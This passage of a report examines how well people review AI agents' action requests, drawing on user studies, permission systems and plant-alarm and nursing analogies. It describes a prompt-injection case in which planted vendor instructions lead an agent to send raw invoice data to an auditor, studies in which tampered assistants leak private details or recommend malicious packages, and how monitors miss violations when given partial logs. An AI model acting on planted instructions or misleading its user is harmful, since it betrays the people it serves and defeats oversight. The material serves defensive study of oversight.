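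Participants' regret about what they approved would be better evidence. At the end, they saw a list of the actions that had run and marked each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". An approved action that the same person later marked "Not what I wanted" would be a fairly clear failure of review, but Yan did not analyze these answers. They would be hard to interpret anyway, since participants, like Anthropic's testers, had nothing of their own at stake.

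Participants' sense of control also didn't indicate how well they were protected. They reported high control under all three designs, and none of the ratings differed reliably between the rules group and the others.

Fatigue probably doesn't explain these approvals. Nobody saw more than 18 prompts, the study took about 11 minutes on average, and participants spent roughly 8 to 12 seconds on each decision. Results could be worse in longer use, both because of fatigue and because people would get less practice at refusing. This agent overreached in 39% of its actions, far more often than a product that people keep using would.

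For a safety case, the 60% blocked by the approve-all group is therefore a catch rate for actions outside the task, not for harmful actions. The same people refused only about 6% of required actions, so they were clearly distinguishing required actions from those outside the task. To measure a catch rate for harm, an operator would need to seed requests that no user would want, such as a payment to a stranger.

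### When to ask

In Yan's experiment, the designs differed mainly in which actions produced a prompt. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied how often an agent should pause during a long task so that a person can check its work. Suppose the agent takes *n* steps between checks and gets each one right with probability *p*. The chance that all of them are right is *p*ⁿ, and the chance that the first mistake comes at step *m* is *p*ᵐ⁻¹ × (1 − *p*). The person then inspects *m* steps to find the mistake, and the agent redoes the *n* − *m* + 1 steps from there onward. If *C* is the time needed to confirm the result, *D* the time to inspect one step and *R* the time to redo one, then

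expected time for the check = *C* + the sum, for *m* from 1 to *n*, of *p*ᵐ⁻¹ × (1 − *p*) × [*m* × *D* + (*n* − *m* + 1) × *R*]

The model adds the expected time for the rest of the task and works backward from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest total.

In the study's shopping task, the agent took eight steps, got each right 87.5% of the time and needed 20 seconds to redo a step. At that rate, it would finish without a mistake in about a third of runs. With a check only at the end, a mistake in the first step means redoing all eight steps, which takes 160 seconds. Adding a check after step four cuts that to four steps and 80 seconds. If the mistake comes in the last step, the earlier check only adds time.

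The researchers had 48 people supervise simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game, with checks either on the model's schedule or only at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time per task from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The time saved depended on when the mistake happened: scheduled checks saved about 29% when it came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when it came late.

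These results are good evidence about saving time but weak evidence about safety. The model assumes that a person who checks a wrong result will recognize it, but in the researchers' preliminary study, participants failed to identify a mistake in 5 of 40 trials. Scheduled checks also come after the agent has acted, which is fine for a shopping cart that can still be changed but too late for an email that has already been sent.

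The model includes only time, so it would rarely schedule a check on a reliable step, however much damage a mistake could do. If an agent deletes the wrong database once in 1,000 attempts, and each mistake loses 100 hours of work, the expected loss is six minutes per deletion. A reviewer who catches half of these mistakes would save three minutes per deletion, which easily justifies a ten-second check. In general, a check is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the time lost and by the reviewer's catch rate, exceeds the time the review takes. Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory checks on high-stakes actions to future work.

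Asking earlier may also help because someone reviewing a plan can correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. Participants in Yan's experiment instead judged each action separately. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, though perhaps only because plans are more often wrong.

### Learning from past approvals

Yan suggests that software could turn repeated approvals into a narrower rule for the user to confirm. For example, it could offer to allow messages to one colleague and keep asking about everyone else.

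Li, Khabra and colleagues (*Options, Not Clicks*, 2026) built a system, ConLeash, that works roughly this way. When the agent asks to search for pricing data, the user can allow searches within the sales folder. Later searches there run without a prompt, but a search of the user's whole home directory triggers a new prompt. Users can also set firm limits in advance, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. ConLeash enforces these limits regardless of later approvals, and tracks sensitive data even after the agent compresses it into another file.

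On 984 test sequences, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless actions run without a prompt and detected 99.4% of the actions that went beyond what the user had allowed. In 50 real agent sessions, it detected 278 of 291 such actions (95.5%). Unless a detected action breaks a firm limit, ConLeash only asks the user whether to allow it. If users then refused 54% of these requests, as Yan's automated-review group did with overreach, about 51% of the overreaching actions would be stopped.

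Other systems learn from a user's approvals without asking the user to confirm what they have learned. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks after each approval or refusal. Five approvals of changes to a minor file make it less likely to ask about that file, and three refusals on a more sensitive file make it more likely to ask. The agent also lets the developer set hard limits and withdraw permissions it has learned.

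Careless approvals could teach the agent to ask less often. In tests with invented developers, Hedwig took an approval rate of at least 90% as a sign that a developer wanted fewer interruptions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests, so the average user would meet that threshold whether or not they read the prompts. Hedwig also considers how carefully a developer reviews changes, which might limit the problem.

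The test covered only 11 changes to files and used an invented cautious developer, with no data on a real developer's habits. Another language model judged which changes needed the developer's approval. Hedwig asked about all four that did and two that didn't. Claude Code, which was given the same preferences in written instructions, asked about only two of the four.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, predicted users' decisions about data they hadn't yet been asked to share. The researchers showed 205 people imagined requests from an assistant and trained a model on their answers and those of similar users. The model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, but it predicted that people would share data in 15.2% of the cases where they had refused. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the researchers kept only high-confidence predictions, which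 left about three-quarters of the decisions to the user.

These figures measure how well the model imitates people, including their mistakes. Some requests included data the task didn't need, and participants were warned that this could happen. When participants wrongly believed that such data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A model that learned to make the same choice would count as accurate.

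## What the approval screen shows and what reviewers still miss

Yan's participants could judge every request from the prompt alone, because a $25 lounge pass costs $25 whatever the assistant did beforehand. Whether other requests are safe depends on what the agent has already done. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed it to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so even a careful person would probably approve the request.

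The researchers call this a cumulative violation because a reviewer can recognize it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. In a local violation, such as a transfer to a barred recipient, the request itself contains the evidence.

### Four screens for the same requests

To find out what a reviewer needs to see, the researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four approval screens, 20 people per screen. Everyone decided whether to approve 12 requests involving email, cloud documents or purchasing. Six of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

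The conventional screen showed a short description of the action. The second screen added the exact details, such as the tool, file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

The fourth screen, which the researchers call a ledger, contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the decision. The user's restriction came first, in the user's own words. Below it were the steps that had produced the file, next to the exact transfer awaiting approval. Directly above the buttons, a short statement connected the two. In the invoice case, the statement was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. It did not indicate whether this broke the restriction. The reviewer could open the log entries behind it.

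| Screen | Forbidden requests approved (of 120) | Harmless requests approved (of 120) | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

The catch rate rose from 45% with the short description to 76% with the ledger. People approved 37 fewer forbidden requests with the ledger, and giving them more information accounts for 27 of the 37. The researchers give no margin of error for the effect of the added information, but it is probably real. Even if each person's six answers to forbidden requests counted as only three independent ones, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 1% of the time.

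The benefit of rearranging the facts is much less certain. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer forbidden requests with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the ledger may help a great deal or not at all. It seemed to save about five seconds per decision, although the interval for that saving barely excludes zero. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each screen. A single statement may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

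The experiment also can't show which information on the third screen mattered most, because the restriction and the log appeared together. A designer would want to know, since the restriction takes only one line to show and the log takes up most of the reading time.

Half of the requests were forbidden, so participants had far more practice at refusing than any usable agent would give them. They were also unpaid volunteers protecting an imaginary user's data. The catch rates are therefore useful for comparing screens but shouldn't go into a safety case as they stand.

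A lower base rate of forbidden requests also changes the trade-off between the two screens. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 requests are forbidden and that reviewers behave as they did in the study. With the short description, they would stop about 2 of the 5 and refuse 83 harmless requests. With the ledger, they would stop about 4 and refuse 141. Either way, they would refuse about 37 harmless requests for each forbidden one they stopped. At the median time per decision, the 1,000 decisions would take 4.5 hours with the short description and 9.2 hours with the ledger. The rise in needless refusals could be due to chance, since the study recorded 10 with the short description and 17 with the ledger, but the extra reading time is large.

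### The software behind the ledger

The experiment assumed that the ledger's statements were correct. In a real product, software has to work them out, and the researchers built a monitor to do this. It records the calls the agent makes, without relying on the agent's description of them. It also tracks where each file came from. If the agent writes a new file after reading several others, the new file inherits all their origins. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares these records with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

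Inherited origins alone can't show whether the invoice file is honest, because an honest file of totals also comes from raw invoice rows, which the agent has to add up. The monitor also has to check what the agent did with the rows. A reviewer who reads only that the file "came from raw invoice rows" could refuse a good summary.

In a test on 120 violations, the monitor detected 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless actions. Detection of cumulative violations fell from 69 of 80 to 51 of 80 when the monitor received only part of the agent's activity log, which is likely with tools that don't report everything they do. When the monitor misses a violation, the reviewer is worse off than with no monitor, because the screen shows an official-looking account with nothing wrong in it, the same false reassurance that misled the mammogram readers.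 The researchers recommend testing whether reviewers catch deliberately wrong statements.

The researchers also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. Two small language models acting as agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacks without the block, and in 6 and 7 with it. With the block, each agent completed 4 fewer of the 120 harmless tasks. The researchers wrote the attacks, so these results aren't directly comparable with the 24% of forbidden requests that people approved on the ledger screen. But they suggest that software should enforce any restriction it can check, and that people should mainly see the "unknown" cases.

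### When the assistant misleads its user

The monitor gave reviewers an account that the agent couldn't alter, but many people have only the agent's own account. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 303 people would notice that an assistant they were working with was compromised.

Each participant did three of nine tasks, which included choosing the best job candidate, drafting a medical report, assessing code, answering email and picking a way to travel. The researchers had tampered with the assistant in every task, so that it might favor the wrong candidate, leak private details or recommend a malicious software package. Afterwards they asked participants whether anything in the output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted "unsure" as well as "yes".

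Each participant saw one of three warnings: a disclaimer at the start, a small reminder beside every reply, or an alert that interrupted them when the assistant produced something suspicious.

| Warning | Noticed something: everyone | Technical professionals | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside every reply | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

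Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but their counts fit only if it is a share of tasks (47 of the 549 that 183 people completed). Across all three groups, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack. Few understood what they had noticed, and the researchers report that 2.7% correctly identified an attack.

These figures measure whether people noticed a problem. An approval gate also depends on them refusing the action, and someone who noticed a problem might still have accepted the result, so the catch rate in the same tasks could have been lower.

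Technical expertise gave no detectable protection in this study. Across the three groups combined, professionals with advanced technical expertise noticed something in about 12% of their tasks and everyone else in about 15%, a gap that could easily be chance. The researchers call this an "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of the output and assume that the process behind it is sound. Even if the gap is chance, the result weakens a safety case that relies on the reviewers being engineers.

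The stronger warnings seem to have helped, but the group sizes are reported inconsistently. According to the text, random assignment produced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, while the results tables list 183, 60 and 60, and the percentages match the tables. If the groups were that uneven, people may not have been assigned to warnings at random.

The interrupting alert helped most where people could easily check the output. In the cover-letter task, where checking meant reading a letter, noticing rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert. In the web-search task, where it meant opening a search result, noticing rose from 9.8% to 50%. Checking travel prices or whether an email was genuine takes much longer, and in those two tasks noticing rose only from 8–9% to 15%. The percentages are rough because about 20 people saw the alert in each task, but the pattern matches the maze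 experiments, in which explanations helped when they made checking easy.

A real alert would also need software that recognizes suspicious output. The researchers didn't need such software because they had arranged that output themselves. Even so, people who saw the alert reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of their tasks.

Participants who missed the attack after seeing reminders or alerts often said they trusted the assistant more, and one said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". They took the warning as a sign that the system was protecting them. Adding a security notice to an approval screen might therefore make reviewers more likely to approve requests, particularly if the notice also appears on harmless ones.

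Knowing that a task was risky didn't help much either. Participants rated the medical report as the task with the most serious consequences (4.33 out of 5) but noticed a problem in it only 7.3% of the time.

### Checks that miss the fault

People who do check an agent's work may check the wrong thing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people use a coding agent to write short Python functions. Each person did six tasks: two where the agent's code was correct, two where it failed the automatic tests supplied, and two where it passed the tests but contained a hidden fault. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

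One task was to total a member's charges. The faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the example in the instructions would not reveal it, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge.

The researchers recorded how far participants got in the 71 hidden-fault tasks with usable results.

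| Stage | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the automatic tests | 65 |
| Checked something related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced a result that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognized the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults by other routes, for a total of 28 (39%). The paper concludes that participants never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden fault, but by its own counts they did so in about half of the tasks. The most common failure, in 23 tasks, was doing only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In another five, participants saw the revealing result but misread it.

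Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had found the fault. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it. In the first round of three tasks, their average confidence was 4.30 for the faults they fixed and 4.12 for those they missed. It stayed about as high in the second round, after they had seen their first-round results. A reviewer's stated confidence therefore gives an operator little evidence that the review caught the fault.

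Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of that difference must be time spent repairing the code rather than extra care. People who found the fault also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. An operator who measured activity by clicks and keystrokes would count that time as idle.

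Skill in Python did help. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study by Dissanayake and colleagues included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the hidden faults were ordinary coding errors, which programmers learn to look for. Technical training may help less against a compromised assistant that looks competent.

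Participants resolved 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second. They did extra checks about 92% of the time in both rounds, but recognized many more of the faults in the second. Seeing their results may have taught them what to look for, or they may have improved through practice alone. One participant said that failing a task they had expected to pass suggested there was "a trap in the questions". If feedback was the cause, operators who use seeded test requests should tell reviewers which ones they missed.

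The extra scrutiny may not last. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visibly failed task, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is only weak evidence that one good result is enough to make people relax.

A better view of an agent's steps can raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors in step-by-step records of an agent's work and found the long lists overwhelming. Summaries were shorter but could hide the errors. A redesigned display made participants more confident, especially when they were wrong. One possible reason is that it used green ticks to mark requirements as met, and some of the ticks were wrong.

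### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

People in the coding study reviewed a finished product, but people can also watch an agent work and stop it when something looks wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using web pages with dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data.

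Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, on eight others. They watched recordings of the agent. Letting a recording play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as refusal. Every page contained one of 16 dark patterns.

Averaged over the 16 patterns, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. According to the paper's text, supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in its table the avoidance rate with supervision is higher in 10, equal in 4 and lower in 2.

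Much of this improvement may come from the agent. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user in the other 5. Those five are the decisions an approval gate would send to a person.

| Manipulation | Avoided alone | Avoided while supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
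| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Supervisors avoided these five 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone, but nearly half of the manipulations still got past the supervisor. Only about 11 people saw each task in each condition, so the figures in individual rows are imprecise.

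Supervisors often did well by being cautious. Many didn't spot the manipulation but stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. They lost nothing by skipping a recording, and every page contained a manipulation, so the study can't show how many harmless tasks the same caution would have stopped.

Supervising also narrowed what people looked at. Several participants said they had looked only at the product the agent selected and had missed manipulations elsewhere on the page. When asked, people reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Someone who approves a purchase may therefore confirm that the item matches the request without noticing that the page had a cheaper one.

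The screen made this worse. It showed the agent's written plan on one side and the browser on the other, and eight participants said they switched back and forth and missed actions as a result. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Reviewers who are working out what the agent is doing have less attention left to judge whether it should be doing it.

### What a screen should show

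A good approval screen shows the exact action that will run, taken from the software's own record. In the four-screen study, adding those details cut approvals of forbidden requests from 66 to 52 of 120 and added about seven seconds to each decision. The details can still be hard to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a prompt that appeared when a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a long script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and then searched for the old and new words, although the only effect was the one-word change. It also included an option to stop asking about that type of editing command.

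The screen should therefore also state the action's consequence. For file changes, software can find this by running the command on a staged copy, as Caper does. The researchers who reported the Codex prompt built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts or discards them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents that could see those effects noticed and reversed them in 8. In the other three, the agent thought the effects were intentional and left them for the user's final review. It is uncertain whether the user would catch them, given how many faults reviewers of finished code missed in the Python study.

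Staging can't help with actions that take effect outside the copy. Once the agent has read a password, that can't be undone, so YoloFS asks first and names the file, whichever command the agent uses to reach it. Sending email is similar. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), almost all the students who used a general-purpose agent were dissatisfied that it sent an email without showing it to them first. Even those who wanted no interruptions while it searched for files wanted to confirm before it sent anything.

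Showing the user's own restriction gives the reviewer something to compare the action with. The monitor's results provide some support for this. When the researchers removed its comparison with the restriction and left only general warnings about sensitive actions, it detected 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and its false alarms tripled. People might also do worse with a prompt that only labels an action "sensitive". But a user who typed "sort out the invoices" has set no restriction to show. The software would have to ask for one before starting, for example whether the auditor may see individual invoices.

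Finally, the reviewer needs a quick way to check the information on the screen. In the invoice case, this could be a link to report.csv, where the reviewer could spot rows of individual invoices in a second or two. This is better than a green tick, which the reviewer can only take on trust. Tang and colleagues recommend that confirmations show what the agent inspected, which options it considered and which warning signs it found. That would help a supervisor whose view has narrowed to one product, as long as the information is brief and appears next to the choice.

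A screen with all of this takes longer to read, and workload ratings in the four-screen study were much higher for the log and the ledger than for the short description. Operators can use such a screen for only a small number of requests, so it still matters which actions they send to a person. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes a comparison of ways to oversee computer-using agents. In that comparison, the oversight method affected how often people encountered a problematic action more than it affected their ability to correct one.

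## Plant alarms and the credit engineers give a human response

Operators at refineries and chemical plants also receive more alarms than they can handle. Engineers there limit the number of alarms and quantify how much a safety argument may rely on the operator who answers them.

### The Milford Haven explosion

On the morning of Sunday, July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, summarizes its investigation in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. Staff shut down all but the main unit of the cracking plant, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. A valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept filling the vessel with flammable liquid, which escaped through the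 pressure relief system toward the flare, where the refinery burns off waste gas. The flare system could not handle that much liquid, and a pipe gave way about five hours after the trouble began. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapor escaped and exploded, and the fires burned until Tuesday evening.

Alarms had been sounding throughout those five hours. According to *Better alarm handling*, an HSE information sheet, the two operators had to recognize, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. Even if they split the alarms evenly, each operator had less than five seconds per alarm on average.

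Besides the alarms, HSE blames poor maintenance, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, control screens that gave no overview, and attempts to keep the unit running. Fewer alarms might have given the operators time to work out why the vessel kept filling, but the screen would still have wrongly shown the valve as open.

### Limits on alarms

The usual limits on plant alarms come from three publications. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a trade body, first published its guideline, EEMUA 191, in 1999, and the latest edition is the fourth, EEMUA (2024). The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009, and the third publication is the international standard IEC 62682. According to ABB, a control system manufacturer, EEMUA 191 recommends an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten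 minutes after a major upset. Emerson, another manufacturer, lists slightly looser targets per operator as typical, along with the levels at which a plant should act.

| Measure | Target | Act when it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per hour | under 12 | 18 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | 10 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | under 1% | 5% |
| Alarms marked high priority | about 5% | 15% |

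The Milford Haven operators received 25 times the limit for alarms in ten minutes. Even at the limit, according to Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips*, operators can keep up only for short periods and only if the alarms are simple. It also reports that rates of thousands of alarms a day are common, while Emerson's target is equivalent to fewer than 288 a day. Plants may therefore have to cut alarms by a factor of about ten to meet EEMUA 191, as the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes.

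Coding agents can easily exceed these limits. The developer who complained of having to click something every ten seconds was describing 60 prompts in ten minutes, six times the limit. A prompt about running a test takes less thought than an alarm about rising pressure, so the plant limits don't transfer directly, but the difference would have to be large to justify that rate. Meeting the limits doesn't show that operators respond correctly, and neither does an approval rate.

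To reduce the number of alarms, engineers review each one and ask what the operator must do about it and by when. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says that every alarm should have a defined response and should sound early enough for the operator to carry it out. If nobody can name a response, the event shouldn't be an alarm. IChemE (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, gives "pump stopped" as an example of a normal event that shouldn't trigger an alarm. The control system can log it instead.

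This is a better starting point than an override rate because it depends on what the alarm is for, not on how people respond. A designer could do the same for an agent by asking, for each type of prompt, what in it might give a user a reason to refuse. If there is nothing, the agent should probably run the action and log it.

### Layers of protection analysis

Engineers also need to know how much safer the remaining alarms make the plant. Many use layers of protection analysis, a simplified way of estimating risk that dates from the early 1990s. They take one accident at a time, estimate how often its cause occurs, and list the safeguards that could each stop it without help from the others. Each safeguard gets a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it doesn't work when needed. Then

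accident frequency = frequency of the cause × the failure probabilities of all the safeguards multiplied together

A safeguard's credit is the risk reduction that an analysis may count for it. In an example from Aqua Energy Expo's *Basic Introduction to SIL Assessment using Layers of Protection Analysis* (2023), two safeguards that reduce risk by factors of 10 and 100 lower a frequency from 2.5 to 0.0025. A company then compares the result with the frequency it will tolerate.

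An operator who responds to an alarm can be one of these safeguards. In its guidance on control systems, HSE gives 0.1 as the typical chance that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. HSE accepts that a figure as low as 0.01, but no lower, may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and regular reviews of all three.

In practice, 0.1 is the lowest failure probability engineers can claim for an operator's response to an ordinary alarm. A company that claims more than a tenfold reduction in risk has to manage the alarm, the operator and the equipment together as a safety system under the much stricter standard BS EN 61511, according to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. Purdue University's teaching material says an analysis shouldn't count the operator more than once, however many alarms sound.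 The 0.1 figure is a convention rather than a measurement from a particular control room. HSE doesn't set a reliability figure for operators in its guidance for inspectors, and it warns that the methods for calculating one require experts and are prone to error.

Suppose the level controller in a fuel tank fails once in ten years, and the tank then overflows unless something stops the flow. An alarm prompts an operator to close a valve, and a separate automatic cut-off fails one time in 100. The company tolerates one overflow in 5,000 years.

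| Operator's response | Chance of failure | Overflows per year | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | one in 10,000 years |
| Correct half the time | 0.5 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0005 | one in 2,000 years |
| No credit | 1 | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | one in 1,000 years |

The tank is acceptable only with the credit. Without it, the company needs another safeguard or a cut-off at least five times as reliable. The first and second rows differ only in how well the operator really responds, and the company may not find that out for decades.

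The failure probability also has to cover everything the response depends on. If the sensor and the valve each fail one time in 100 and the operator fails one time in ten, the whole response works 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 88%, of the time, which is less than the 90% needed for a tenfold risk reduction. *Understanding IPL Boundaries* (Dowell, 2018) warns that a company that leaves parts out is "deluding itself on the risk reduction".

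### What the operator needs before the credit counts

The alarm must not depend on whatever has gone wrong. In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, and the vapor exploded. The tank's level gauge had stuck, and the control room alarms relied on its readings, so they never sounded. A separate cut-off switch didn't work either. An analysis that had counted the gauge and the alarms as two safeguards would have counted one safeguard twice.

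The operator needs enough time to decide and act. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool that tests whether even one tenfold credit is justified, by comparing the time available with the time the operator needs. The control room also has to be staffed at all times, and the alarm has to be a signal that demands attention, not just a reading on a display.

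The operator needs a written procedure and training in it. According to HSE's guidance on control systems, EEMUA 191 recommends a "simple, obvious and invariant" response for alarms credited with more than a tenfold risk reduction. Those alarms should also look different from all others and stay visible while the problem lasts, and the company should state and verify the operator's workload and performance. Training matters partly because most failures happen before the operator touches anything. According to Chemical Engineering Progress (2017), an operator who knows what to do seldom turns the wrong valve, and nuisance alarms, alarm floods, bad displays and inadequate training set operators up to fail.

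Finally, the company has to test the arrangement. An alarm that someone switched off for maintenance and forgot to turn back on is as silent as a working alarm when nothing is wrong. Engineers can feed a false signal into the sensor and see whether the alarm sounds and the operator responds. This is the plant equivalent of a seeded test request.

### What a second signer adds

Organizations that doubt one reviewer often add a second, but whether this helps depends partly on how the two are connected. *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* notes that some alarms need correct responses from two operators. If one has to radio the other to close a valve, and each is right 90% of the time, the pair succeeds only 81% of the time. A second person helps more at a gate that needs two approvals, because either person can stop the action. However, it also nearly doubles the needless refusals.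 If each signer independently refuses 3% of harmless requests, the pair refuses nearly 6%.

If two signers each miss 10% of dangerous requests and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%. Engineers who estimate human error for nuclear power plants have long refused to assume that mistakes are unrelated. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) sets out a method with five levels of dependence between one person's failure and the next person's. If *N* is the chance that the second person fails when working alone, the chance that they fail after the first has failed is (1 + 19*N*)/20 at low dependence, (1 + 6*N*)/7 at moderate and (1 + *N*)/2 at high. This is equivalent to assuming that the second person repeats the first one's mistake 5%, 14% or 50% of the time and otherwise judges independently. The table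 applies the method to the two signers.

| Dependence | Second signer misses what the first missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 10% |

At high dependence, the second signer catches slightly less than half of the errors the first one misses. SPAR-H, a later method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets the level of dependence based on whether the same crew performs both actions, how close together the actions are in time and place, and whether the second person gets any new information. Under SPAR-H, two colleagues who look at the same prompt a minute apart would count as highly or completely dependent.

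The percentages are poorly supported. In a 2026 conference paper, Yang and Park note that the values behind these equations had no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them as data came in, but analysts have kept using them unchanged.

Anthropic's tester study offers a rough check. Testers missed 86% of all the planted commands, and 95% of those that the classifier had also missed. For a reviewer who misses 86% overall, the equations give 88% under moderate dependence and 93% under high dependence, though they were meant for plant crews, not for a person paired with software. Nothing suggests that the testers saw the classifier's answers, yet the testers and the classifier made overlapping mistakes, so separating two reviewers may not make them independent.

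### Nurses who check each other

Hospitals have the best direct evidence on second checkers, because many require two nurses to check a child's medicine. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers follow 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

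The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed one for 93.5% of them, which would look excellent in an audit, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. The researchers call the other 3,296 primed checks, meaning that one nurse told the other something that could influence the answer, such as the dose she had worked out.

Where the hospital required double-checks, doses that got one had about the same odds of an error as those that didn't (odds ratio 0.89, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.21). Westbrook and colleagues conclude that primed checks brought no benefit. That is a little strong, because only 231 doses went without a full check, and the interval is consistent with a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error. It does rule out anything near the tenfold reduction expected from multiplying two error rates. The study included only 36 independent checks,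 too few to show whether those work.

Double-checks did seem to help when nurses chose to do them. Nurses double-checked 26% of the doses that didn't require it, and the odds of an error on those were 29% lower than on the rest. A nurse who asks for a second opinion may have a specific doubt, which gives the second nurse something to look for. It may also be that more careful nurses ask more often and would have made fewer errors anyway.

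Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, report that earlier reviews also found too little evidence to say that two nurses make fewer errors than one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the second check can go wrong when each nurse leaves the responsibility to the other, a junior nurse hesitates to question a senior one, or a hospital counts a signature as a check. They recommend saving independent checks for the riskiest situations and providing the staff to do them.

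For an agent's most dangerous actions, a second signer is probably worth having only if the software hides the first signer's answer. It is better still if the two see different evidence, such as the command for the first and a list of the files it would change for the second. An operator could then measure how many seeded test requests the second signer catches after the first has approved them, and limit its claim about the second signer to that result.

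### How an approval prompt compares

Based on the products and studies described so far, approval prompts meet the conditions that software can satisfy but mostly fail those that concern the person approving.

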